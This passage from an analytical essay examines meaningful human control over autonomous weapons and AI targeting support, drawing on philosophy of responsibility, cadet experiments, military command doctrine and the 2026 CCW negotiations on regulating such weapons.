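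Under Fischer and Ravizza's theory, therefore, operators who would approve a strike whatever the moral reasons against it do not have guidance control. Finding out how many operators are like that requires empirical evidence, which the theory does not provide.

Miller's definition of human control would suit Schwarz's purpose better. It requires the controller to understand what she controls, to respond to moral reasons as moral reasons, and to be able to do otherwise. Under this definition, speed directly threatens control. Yet Miller concludes that some weapons which fire unless a person overrides them are morally acceptable, if that person has enough time and information to judge reliably.

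### Cadets who felt less responsible

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prevel and colleagues (2023) asked 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. The cadets saw a radar-like grid showing 100 groups of ten allied soldiers and at most one enemy. If they left the enemy alone, five allies would die. If they attacked, the enemy would die, but so might any allies within five cells of him. The risk to those allies fell from 50 per cent in the nearest cells to 10 per cent in the furthest. With 20 allies at a risk of 30 per cent, for example, an attack would kill six allies on average, one more than would die if the cadet held fire.

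The software offered three levels of help. At the lowest, it only marked the danger area around the enemy. At the middle level, it added a coloured scale showing the risk to allies, and at the highest, it recommended the choice that would lead to fewer allied deaths on average. After each block of trials, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating fell from 84 with the least help to 72 with the scale and 59 with the recommendation. Both lower ratings were statistically significantly different from 84, but not from each other.

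The cadets' behaviour changed much less than their ratings, so they seem to have felt less responsible for decisions they still made in much the same way. They attacked in about 54 per cent of the dilemmas, and the level of help did not significantly change this. Across all trials, they made the choice that led to fewer deaths 94.1 per cent of the time with the least help and 95.8 per cent with a recommendation, also not a significant difference. They spent an average of 4.6 seconds on a dilemma, about twice as long as on an attack that put no allies at risk, and a recommendation did not significantly shorten this.

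Salatino and colleagues also indirectly measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing something. The cadets estimated the time between confirming their choice and hearing a tone. People tend to perceive the interval between an action and its effect as shorter when they acted deliberately, so psychologists treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. The cadets' estimates did not vary significantly with the level of help.

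In a later experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets again played drone operators, with no AI, an aggressive AI or a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in morally difficult situations, and they reported less responsibility with either AI. The indirect timing measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the difficult situations. In the 2023 experiment, it had shown a weaker sense of agency in the dilemmas than in the simple trials, so it is hard to draw any conclusion from this measure.

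The fall in reported responsibility deserves more weight because it appeared in both experiments. But neither experiment compared the software with a human adviser, and a staff officer's recommendation might have had the same effect. The 2023 dilemmas were also unusually simple, since only allied soldiers were at risk, the cadets knew the probabilities, and the recommendation was based on correct arithmetic. An operator who accepts such a recommendation has not obviously given up any moral judgement.

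### Feeling responsible and being responsible

A cadet who rates her responsibility at 59 instead of 84 presses the same key and has the same power to refuse. She feels less responsible, but nothing in Fischer and Ravizza's account implies that she is less responsible. Felt and actual responsibility often differ. A careful driver who hits a child that ran into the road may feel guilty for years, while a drunk driver may feel nothing. Schwarz mentions post-traumatic stress among drone operators as a sign of their burden. Their distress shows that the work affects them, but it doesn't show whether they judged their targets well.

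The lower rating may be accurate. If other people designed the recommendation, they share responsibility for its effects, and a cadet who reports feeling less responsible may be acknowledging this.

Feelings of responsibility still matter, because someone who feels less responsible may take less care. In the money game of *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in deciding how much to give somebody else gave significantly less. Those with more concern for others were more likely to involve the AI, perhaps because deciding for themselves to keep the money would have troubled them more. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, who behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI. Many later wanted to go back to doing the tasks themselves.

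These participants were civilians, and the temptation in the money game was to keep money. A drone operator has no similar gain from a wrongful strike, but she may be relieved to avoid the decision, and the software could let her do so hundreds of times a week.

An operator who stopped feeling responsible altogether, and sincerely thought that the machine did the killing, would no longer meet Schwarz's first requirement. That would be a more serious failure than carelessness. The cadets were far from this point, since their average of 59 is well above the midpoint of the scale.

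### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses the term "moral deskilling" for the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. In her view, people acquire good judgement much as they learn a craft, by facing real situations, making decisions and learning from the results. If a machine takes over those decisions, people may lose the skill or never develop it. An officer who has approved 20,000 recommendations may never have learned to ask the questions that her predecessor learned to ask by investigating 200 ambiguous vehicles and being wrong about some of them.

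Schwarz ends her article with the same worry, calling it a paradox that armed forces adopt these systems partly to reduce morally risky decisions and may lose their moral competence as a result. If she is right, the damage would extend to later weapons, because officers who had lost that competence would set poor limits for them and write poor orders for their use.

The argument assumes that soldiers had this practice before the software, but many, such as artillery crews who fired at coordinates, did not. It also assumes that software removes the difficult cases. A program would give an operator more practice at hard decisions than she had before if it reliably handled the obvious tanks and passed every doubtful vehicle to her, but less if it labelled the doubtful vehicles with confidence.

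Schwarz did not measure soldiers' moral judgement before and after they worked with such systems. Salatino and colleagues did not measure long-term change in the Belgian cadets either, since they compared blocks of trials within one experiment, not years of service. They do list skill decay among the known drawbacks of automation, along with poorer performance when people have to return to manual control. This makes it plausible that an operator who relies on targeting software will become worse at finding tanks without it.

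It is weaker evidence about moral skill. A pilot who has lost some ability to land by hand makes visibly worse landings, but people may disagree about whether an officer has judged a strike badly. Officers also practise moral judgement outside targeting, such as when disciplining a subordinate or dealing with civilians at a checkpoint, so moral judgement may fade more slowly than a technical skill. But an operator may never learn that a strike she approved killed the wrong person, in which case she would gain little from practice, with or without the software.

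A proper test would follow two similar groups of officers for a year, one working with the software and one without, and then give both groups the same difficult cases to judge without it. Examiners could count how many officers in each group noticed the people beside the target, asked how old the intelligence was, or considered waiting, so they would not need to agree on the right decision in each case.

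### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In 2007 the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons could make it impossible to hold anyone fairly responsible for a wrongful killing. The programmers may have warned everyone that the weapon's behaviour was unpredictable. The commander ordered its use but did not choose the target and could not have predicted it. The weapon chose the target, but it can't suffer punishment. Sparrow thought that fighting a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths, so armies should not use a weapon that leaves this responsibility gap.

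Miller replies that unpredictability does not remove responsibility. If politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon might do something terrible and deployed it anyway, they are morally responsible when it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. This seems right about known risks, since people blame somebody who fires a gun into a crowd even though he can't predict whom he will hit.

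To explain how people can share responsibility, Miller describes a drone strike on a man who is burying a bomb. A soldier on the ground reports him, analysts correctly conclude from video that he is laying a bomb, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each person acts intentionally, expecting the others to do their part, and all pursue the same end. Miller concludes that each is responsible for the killing jointly with the others, so involving more people does not divide the responsibility into smaller shares. He also proposes that armed forces design roles so that particular people have a duty to prevent particular failures. A court could then hold a whole unit criminally liable and punish commanders more heavily than their subordinates.

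This partly answers Hannah Arendt's remark that where all are guilty, nobody is. But it works best when people share a goal. If the software mistakes a school bus for a troop transport, nobody involved wanted to kill children, and the engineer who trained its image classifier may not have known that an army would use it. Miller can still blame people for jointly failing to prevent the error if they should have foreseen it. If they took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody is to blame, as can be the case when a well-maintained shell misfires.

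The opposite problem can also arise, where the nearest human takes the blame for a system he barely controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. The self-driving Uber case, in which only the driver faced a criminal charge, fits this description.

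The law may not correct this. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out that legal decisions about causation often rest on the same common-sense intuitions that people use outside court. Those intuitions lead people to see the person who pressed the button as the cause of a strike, rather than a default setting that somebody chose two years earlier.

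However, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether a person or a machine. The more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. People therefore assign blame differently from Miller's theory, in which one person's responsibility need not reduce anyone else's. A manufacturer that persuades the public its software worked as designed may shift more of the blame onto the operator.

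Joint responsibility could itself produce a crumple zone if armies applied it carelessly. Miller holds operators responsible partly because they freely choose to pull the trigger, and he expects analysts to resist relying too much on the software. These standards are fair only if people have the means to meet them. An analyst with 20 seconds and no second source of evidence had little chance of catching the error, so more of the blame should fall on whoever set that limit.

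Even if blame were assigned perfectly, that would not show that anyone had control. Investigators might correctly identify six people who should have acted differently in the months before a strike, although none of them could have stopped it once the weapon was in the air. The prospect of blame may make such people more careful next time, but this helps with control over future attacks only if they know what to change.

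### The choice not to kill

In *Programmed to Obey*, the Israeli lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume that autonomous weapons may one day follow the law of war better than soldiers do, but still object to them. The law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, so a soldier can always decide not to shoot. A weapon that attacks everything the law allows would make these attacks routine. This argument for human control does not depend on blame or accuracy.

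Their main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, as discussed by the philosopher Michael Walzer. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, partly because a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature".

Shany and Shereshevsky's case rests on more than compassion. They would value Orwell's freedom to hold fire even if he had used it on a whim. They think soldiers need some choice to preserve their humanity, and people under attack need to be able to hope that their fate is not settled. They see both as part of human dignity, because a dignified life includes the belief that nobody has decided its course in advance.

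The argument explains why somebody might object even to a weapon that never made a legal mistake. It also explains more clearly than Schwarz does what disappears when no person decides. But an outcome can be open without anyone making a choice. The man with the trousers may live because a classifier fails to recognise him. For the lawyers' argument to work, what matters must be that another person could have spared him, not that he had a chance of survival.

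They accept two qualifications. If autonomous weapons reduced suffering dramatically, that could outweigh the loss of choice. Engineers might also build weapons that sometimes hold back when the law would let them fire, which would weaken the argument, although they see few signs that states plan to build them. A commander can already do something similar by forbidding attacks on retreating soldiers, but her order must specify in advance whom to spare, so it wouldn't cover cases no commander would foresee, such as the one involving the trousers.

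Shany and Shereshevsky see an important moral difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, because a person who receives a recommendation can still refuse it. That difference shrinks when operators defer to the system. An operator who approves nearly everything formally still decides, but the person targeted may be hardly more likely to be spared than if a machine decided. She also needs to see the target as a fellow human, as Orwell did. If the screen shows only a yellow box and a score, she can't see the details that might have stopped her.

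### Compared with real soldiers

People who choose freely can also choose to murder. Soldiers have killed civilians out of fear, anger and revenge, or because they were ordered to. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who proposed an ethics module for autonomous weapons, argues that it is fair to compare these weapons with soldiers as they actually behave. A robot does not panic, and because it has no need to protect itself, it can hold its fire until somebody else shoots. Kevin Jon Heller, a lawyer quoted by Shany and Shereshevsky, adds that anyone who counts the enemies saved by compassion must also count the civilians soldiers kill deliberately.

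This is a serious objection to Schwarz, who contrasts machines with human beings at their best. She writes that people can forgive, take pity and sacrifice themselves, but says much less about what else they do in war. A terrified nineteen-year-old who fires at a car because it failed to stop may not meet her four requirements either. He knows little about the people in the car, he has no time to think, and fear may leave him unable to respond to any reason not to shoot.

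Robots may not behave better than soldiers, however. Miller argues that software cannot follow a moral principle, only a substitute rule based on what sensors can detect, such as shooting at weapon-carrying bipeds in light blue uniforms with no other bipeds near them. He doubts that any such rule will reliably match moral judgement across the changing conditions of a war. Arkin could answer that the robot only needs to do better than frightened soldiers, not judge perfectly. Robots may meet that standard much sooner when defending a ship against missiles than when fighting in a village.

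Suppose, however, that Arkin is right, and that 1,000 enemy soldiers come into view as lawful targets during a campaign. Human soldiers would spare 20 of them out of pity, kill the other 980 and wrongly kill 30 civilians. An autonomous weapon would kill all 1,000 and wrongly kill ten civilians. Both would kill 1,010 people. The weapon would have a much better legal record because it would wrongly kill 20 fewer civilians, but it would also kill the 20 enemy soldiers whom the human soldiers would have spared.

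Most people would probably choose the weapon, since civilians have a stronger claim to protection than soldiers. Given these invented figures, Shany and Shereshevsky might agree, because they allow large reductions in suffering to outweigh the value of choice. But the weapon's better results would not show that anyone had kept control of it. An army that used it would have accepted less human choice in exchange for fewer civilian deaths. It could defend that exchange openly, which would be more honest than calling the result meaningful human control.

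A weapon could also refuse to fire when it detects civilians but leave every decision to attack with a soldier. In the example, if the refusals prevented 20 of the 30 wrongful killings and the soldiers otherwise behaved as before, 990 people would die instead of 1,010, and the 20 whom the soldiers pitied would live. Such a weapon would be of little use against a fast missile, because nobody would have time to approve the shot. But an army that wants to remove the soldier's decision from attacks on people on foot would have to explain what it gains.

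## Whether states are equipped to keep control

Armed forces can answer many doubts about operators by pointing out that no operator controls a weapon alone. Engineers decide what the software can recognise, lawyers review the weapon, analysts propose and check targets, and commanders choose where and when to attack. This distributed control runs from design to deployment. If it works, a strike can still result from careful human decisions, even though an operator with two seconds to approve it may add very little.

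E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, a chapter from a book on remote warfare, cites Merel Ekelhof, a lawyer who has studied military targeting. Her 2019 work is its source for the point that even a fighter pilot's control may not be very meaningful. A pilot may release a guided bomb above the clouds, at coordinates that somebody else supplied. People outside the cockpit make most of the decisions in NATO's targeting process. A commander first sets objectives. Staff develop targets and match weapons to them, and the commander decides which to attack and assigns the forces. A crew then plans and flies the mission, and staff assess the results.

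Several mediocre checks can add up to a good one. Suppose that staff propose 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and that an analyst, a lawyer and a commander check each target in turn. If each of them catches half of the errors that reach them, 50 wrong targets remain after the first check, 25 after the second and 12 or 13 after the third. The share of errors that survives is

(1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)(1 − *c*₃),

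where each *c* is the share that one person catches. This formula assumes that the three people miss different errors. If they all consult the same database entry, they will tend to miss the same ones, and in the worst case 50 wrong targets remain after all three have signed. The school in Minab stood in a targeting database as a military site, and more people reading that entry would not have saved it.

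Distributed control therefore depends more on independent evidence than on the number of people involved. Sometimes a single person near the end of the process has to supply that evidence. One example, cited in E-International Relations, is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rightly doubted a warning system when it reported a nuclear attack. An army that treats its last operator as a formality gives up the chance to catch such an error.

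### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the standard of control with one of command. They think "meaningful human control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. Micromanaging becomes harder as one soldier directs more robots and the robots do more by themselves.

The proposal draws on Australian military doctrine, which separates command from control. Command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Many Western armed forces also profess "mission command", a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. The commander explains what she wants to achieve and why, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and leaves the method to her subordinates. A lieutenant ordered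 to hold a bridge until dark, for example, decides for himself where to put his machine guns. Under the proposal, an officer would direct AI-supported weapons in a broadly similar way.

The proposal fits how officers already work, and it puts the duty on someone with real authority. But it is partly a reply to the view that someone must approve each shot, which few of the main theorists hold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, for instance, do not require this. And a captain who switches on a ship's gun in a clear sector is already exercising something close to command.

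A greater difficulty is that mission command relies on the abilities of human subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge this when they ask whether a machine can meet each principle of mission command, such as trust, shared understanding and initiative, and for several answer "Yes and No". Trust, for example, runs both ways in the Australian doctrine and depends on competence at the task in hand. A commander can have good evidence that a weapon is competent, but the weapon cannot judge whether her orders deserve confidence. If the enemy has left and refugees are crossing the bridge, the lieutenant will see that his orders no longer serve their purpose and may call her to say so, whereas a weapon will do this only if somebody foresaw the situation.

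The lieutenant also answers for his own choices. When the subordinate is a machine, the commander bears that responsibility too, although she has delegated as much as before. She would need to set tighter limits for the weapon than for the lieutenant, but the term "command" suggests looser ones. An armed force could also adopt the new term without its officers learning anything more about their weapons.

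### What the organisation needs

If control lies in the organisation, the state has to maintain one that can exercise it. At a minimum this means:

- Legal review. Before the armed forces field a new weapon, lawyers determine whether its use would break the law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to do this. The lawyers need test results that they can understand, and enough authority to stop the weapon.
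- Realistic testing. Testers who are independent of the manufacturer try the weapon at dusk, in smoke, with a jammed link and against an enemy who is trying to fool it.
- Trained staff. Operators and planners know in which conditions the software fails, and there are enough of them to look for evidence that the software did not use.
- Rules of engagement. Orders specify the permitted targets, area and duration, and what the weapon does when it loses contact.
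- Records. The system stores what its sensors picked up, what it recommended, what the operator saw and how long she took.
- Investigation. People who did not plan the strike examine those records, and the armed forces change or withdraw the weapon if the findings call for it.

Software updates make the first two items much harder than they were for artillery. If a legal review takes three months and the developers issue an update every month, the lawyers will finish reviewing each version after crews have stopped using it. A state could exempt minor updates, but a small change to the training images can reduce errors on lorries and increase them on buses. It would be safer to repeat a fixed set of tests after every update and send the weapon back to the lawyers if error rates rise.

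Governments know that they have not solved the problem of keeping control. In September 2026 the parties to the CCW met to prepare their Review Conference. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, France thought the expert group's report was missing legal reviews of modified systems, the technical characteristics of tests, and how to implement accountability in practice. The United States also wanted more time to discuss when and how states should review modifications.

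Records matter because the other safeguards leave little evidence. If a drone hits an ambulance, investigators with full records might find that the operator approved the strike in three seconds and that the ambulance's markings were visible only on a camera feed she never opened. With no record except her approval, they would probably blame her and leave the display unchanged.

A state can lose these capacities without changing its policy. Throughout the war with Iran, American officials promised that humans would make the decisions, although Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

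### How weapons change the organisation

Schwarz can reply that technology shapes institutions as well as operators. An army that can prepare a target list in minutes may decide it no longer needs the analysts who used to spend hours on it. An American corps reportedly found that 20 people using the Maven software could do the work of 2,000. Cutting staff to match would remove most of the people who might have noticed an outdated entry. Planners could weaken the checks this way without meaning to, because they saw the old staff as waste.

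She takes up this doubt in a later post on military AI governance, written for the ICRC's blog in 2024. She calls for continual checks and for procedures that let an army decline to use a system. These requirements are hard for institutions to meet. Officers who have reorganised their headquarters around a program may have no other way to do the work if they decline to use it.

Institutions also learn from each other what level of control is acceptable. The international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss have studied how autonomous weapons change norms, meaning standards of appropriate action. An article in E-International Relations develops the argument by distinguishing two kinds of practice. Deliberative practices involve reflection or negotiation, such as the talks in Geneva. Non-deliberative practices are what people do while developing, testing and using weapons, usually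 without putting any principle into words. If engineers set a gun to fire unless somebody objects, and other navies buy the gun and keep the setting, the setting can become normal before any diplomat has discussed it.

Drones provide a precedent for autonomous weapons. According to the chapter, access to drones seems to have made targeted killing acceptable to some states, and those states have stretched legal terms such as the "imminence" of a threat. Governments found it easier to justify using force, even though no treaty changed and the new practice was not uniform enough to count as customary law.

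The chapter's main example of autonomous weapons is air defence. It cites a 2017 count of at least 154 weapon systems with autonomous features that support targeting. Russia's S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once, and it is hard to see how one person could supervise that in detail. The Patriot accidents of 2003 showed that a crew may have little information that would lead it to doubt its system, yet armed forces kept using the Patriot. On this argument, when diplomats began to debate meaningful human control in the 2010s, they were arguing against a standard that crews and engineers had already set.

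The argument is a good explanation of why a minimal human role no longer surprises anyone, but it is less convincing as proof that states have accepted that role in general. The chapter's evidence for acceptance is largely the absence of protest, yet it also cites a summary of a report in which a Pentagon advisory panel found that the Patriot had been given too much autonomy. Navies may accept automatic fire against missiles because nothing else would save the ship. They could still reject it against lorries, and the US Navy kept a person in the loop when it adapted the Phalanx gun for use against boats and helicopters.

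Governments can also reject an established practice. In 1997, more than 120 states signed a ban on anti-personnel mines, which armies had used for decades. Which side has to justify its position seems to depend on existing practice. After 40 years of automatic air defence, someone who wants a person to approve each attack has to explain why, while the manufacturer doesn't have to justify leaving that approval out.

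Secrecy makes this influence harder to resist. In 2016 Azerbaijan reportedly used a Harop, an Israeli loitering munition that can attack autonomously, against a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh and killed seven people, allegedly Armenian military volunteers. Its reported ability to attack autonomously does not establish that it did so here. If nobody outside the armed forces knows which mode a crew used, other states can't object to autonomous attacks, and the crew's commanders may never have to defend them.

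### What governments promise and what they field

The United States has a detailed public policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. Hepworth and colleagues call its definition of an autonomous weapon the most commonly cited one. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and "appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "context-appropriate" was in the UN draft. At the September meeting, the American delegate described the group's explanation of control and human judgement as one of its two main advances.

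American practice has moved faster than this policy, both in the Maven-supported strikes on Iran and in the Pentagon's plans for AI agents. None of this necessarily violates the directive, since people formally approved the strikes. But the same military could meet the directive's standard with ten civilian-harm specialists or with one, so the standard does not constrain it much. In fairness, the gap between policy and practice is visible partly because American officials publish their policy and testify about their software.

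Britain's gap is mostly a matter of definition, because the Ministry of Defence used its own very narrow definition of autonomous weapons when it denied having any. E-International Relations uses the broader definition and lists the British Taranis, an uncrewed combat aircraft, among weapons with AI-driven autonomy. Taranis was experimental and never entered service, so it shows what Britain explored more than what it uses. In September the British delegate "warmly" welcomed the experts' report and asked for a way forward with broad support, but did not take a position on whether the result should be binding.

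China used a similarly narrow definition to support a ban. Hepworth and colleagues note that it publicly backed one in 2018, on criteria they consider technologically and logically implausible. One criterion in its position paper that year was that nobody could terminate the weapon once it had started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China would have given up very little under the ban. E-International Relations cites a 2014 report of Chinese progress on autonomous ground vehicles, and notes that in 2017 China published an ambitious national plan for AI with much higher spending. China's brief statement in September 2026 supported the continuous development of rules within the CCW and a "mutually acceptable" mandate for further work.

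Russia promises the least. Its delegate called human control important for complying with the law of war, but said that states should decide for themselves on its "specific forms and methods". He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. This position is consistent with fielding the S-400 and developing the Uran-9, an armed ground vehicle. Russia would also set the standard for each weapon itself, so other states could hardly ever show that it had fallen short.

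These statements contain no figures on whether control works. No delegate reported how many weapons their government's lawyers had rejected or how often crews in exercises caught a false target. Two proposals might lead to such evidence. India wanted future meetings to discuss how states apply the agreed principles at home, and the United States suggested voluntary exchanges about national practice. Voluntary exchanges would let a state present only its best programme, but even a selective account of testing would give other governments something to question.

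### The experts' report

The GGE on LAWS spent 30 days in formal session over three years before it adopted its report by consensus. The official date is 4 September 2026, but Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. According to the transcript, the chair proposed on the evening of the 4th that the delegates "stop the clock" and return at 7.30 to finish, which may explain the difference.

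The report characterises autonomous weapons, affirms that the law of war applies to them, and contains measures on control, risk and accountability. Its treatment of control would suit an army that distributes control across its whole organisation. Italy's delegate said that people can exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Yet, according to Human Rights Watch, the final version drops references to design and development, the stages at which engineers choose the training images and set the thresholds. A state that claims to exercise control at those stages has a good argument for distributed control, but the text no longer lists them among the stages where others might expect to see that control.

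Word order may also matter. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty asked the group to link "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Delegates later described the agreed text as referring to "control and human judgment". A lawyer could argue that this wording lets software do some of the controlling. That reading would be strained, since the same text makes people responsible for complying with the law, but careful drafting would have ruled it out.

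Türkiye interpreted the text even more narrowly. Hours before the text was adopted, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye read each "must" as restating a state's existing obligations. This affects legal review in particular, because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also did not want the report read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

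One state's statement does not settle how others should read the text, but the chair accepted the statement for the record without objection, and the report is not binding anyway. Panama's delegate made a similar point for the opposite purpose, regretting that practical guidance on applying human judgement had disappeared and insisting that nobody should use the report to weaken existing prohibitions. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

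### Two more years

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until after 4 a.m. on the 21st. It gave the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators spent hours on a handful of words.

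Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), she also acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but said the path to one was "still open". Procedural disputes had also prevented the conference from reviewing how states implement existing rules, which is a discouraging sign for a convention whose members now hope to regulate far more complicated weapons.

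Counts of how many states want a treaty vary because they measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties (about 55 per cent). The ICRC pointed to 163 states that had supported a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly in October. States outside the CCW can vote in that committee, and supporting a resolution does not commit a government to accept any particular treaty text. An earlier General Assembly resolution had asked only that the experts complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". The CCW adopts protocols by consensus, so a single party can block one even if the other 127 support it.

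### Whether existing law is enough

Governments that oppose a treaty argue that the law of war already covers every weapon. They say an attack on civilians is illegal whether a rifleman or a drone carries it out, so a new rule would add nothing to the prohibition. They also worry about setting detailed rules too early. India warned the meeting against stigmatising emerging technology or impeding legitimate research, and said that states face different security situations. A country with a hostile neighbour may think a strict limit on autonomy would weaken its ability to defend itself.

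The United States made a more hopeful version of this argument in 2018, claiming that autonomous weapons could make it easier to follow the law because they are more precise. E-International Relations calls this speculative, especially for fighting in cities. The US claim may be right for some weapons. But a precise weapon will still hit the wrong building if the database is wrong, so better aim would support the argument only where bad aim was the main cause of civilian deaths.

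Supporters of a treaty accept that existing law applies but doubt that it is clear enough. Austria's delegate feared "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The rule of precautions, for example, does not specify how recent an attacker's information must be. One army may require a picture from the last 15 seconds while another accepts a satellite image from the previous week, and both can claim to follow the rule until a court or a treaty settles the question. The ICRC (2026) supported a draft prohibition on using autonomous weapons when their effects cannot be anticipated and limited. It regarded this as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

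Some campaigners want rules that go beyond clarification. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, would ban all autonomous weapons that target people and any that people cannot meaningfully control (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Existing law does not ban using such weapons against soldiers, so the two sides disagree about more than interpretation. The UN human rights office also warned that such weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals.

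In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urged states to open negotiations before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice". Her concern is close to Bode and Huelss's argument that practice creates norms. If they are right, two more years of talks would give armed forces more time to decide among themselves how little control is enough.

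Treaty supporters disagree about where to negotiate. Some observers and former officers told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. The mine ban came about that way, and it bound its members even though the United States, Russia and China did not join. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks, because it values the participation of the major military powers. A treaty without those powers might still influence them by making certain weapons disreputable. This may work less well for autonomous weapons than for mines, since a government can deny that its drone attacked without approval, and few outsiders could prove otherwise.

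The argument for relying on existing law is strongest when the alternative is a treaty that would merely repeat it, and weaker when the alternative is rules that specify what armies must do, such as retesting after each update or keeping records for investigators. Under existing law, states must infer such duties from general principles, and the governments that call this law sufficient have not shown that they all infer the same ones.

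### A rule and its results

A treaty requiring human control would not show that any state had achieved it. Two states could ratify the same protocol and apply it very differently. The first might test its weapons after every update, hide false targets in exercises, and twice withdraw a drone because crews failed to notice errors. In the second, an officer might sign a form before each mission and copy the search limits from the previous mission. Both states could report that a responsible human exercised judgement over every attack, and the second might sincerely believe it.

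The difference is in ability, and a law can't create ability by demanding it. Nor can a law remove the limits of operators. Requiring an officer to understand her weapon does not give her the test results, and requiring timely intervention does not give her more time to stop a missile. But a rule can make it harder to neglect the work that control requires. A treaty gives a lawyer grounds to insist on seeing the test results, helps a ministry defend the cost of a testing range, and gives an officer grounds to refuse to launch a weapon if nobody will show him its record.

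Such a treaty would also be unusually hard for outsiders to verify. Inspectors can count missiles or look for stockpiled mines, but a drone that requires human approval may differ only in software from one that does not, and somebody could change the setting after the inspectors leave. Türkiye refused to have the report read as requiring access to source code or training data, a position many manufacturers would share.

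But inspectors may not need the code. A state could let them watch an exercise in which crews review 500 targets without being told which 80 are false. If the crews reject 70 of the false targets and 20 of the 420 genuine ones, that is fairly good evidence that they can exercise control in those conditions. If they reject 8 false targets and 42 genuine ones, they have rejected a tenth of each, and the share of false targets among those remaining is the same as before the review. Repeating the exercise after a software update would show whether the crews still knew how the software fails. A government that considers the results too sensitive to publish could share them in confidence with a parliamentary committee or an ally.
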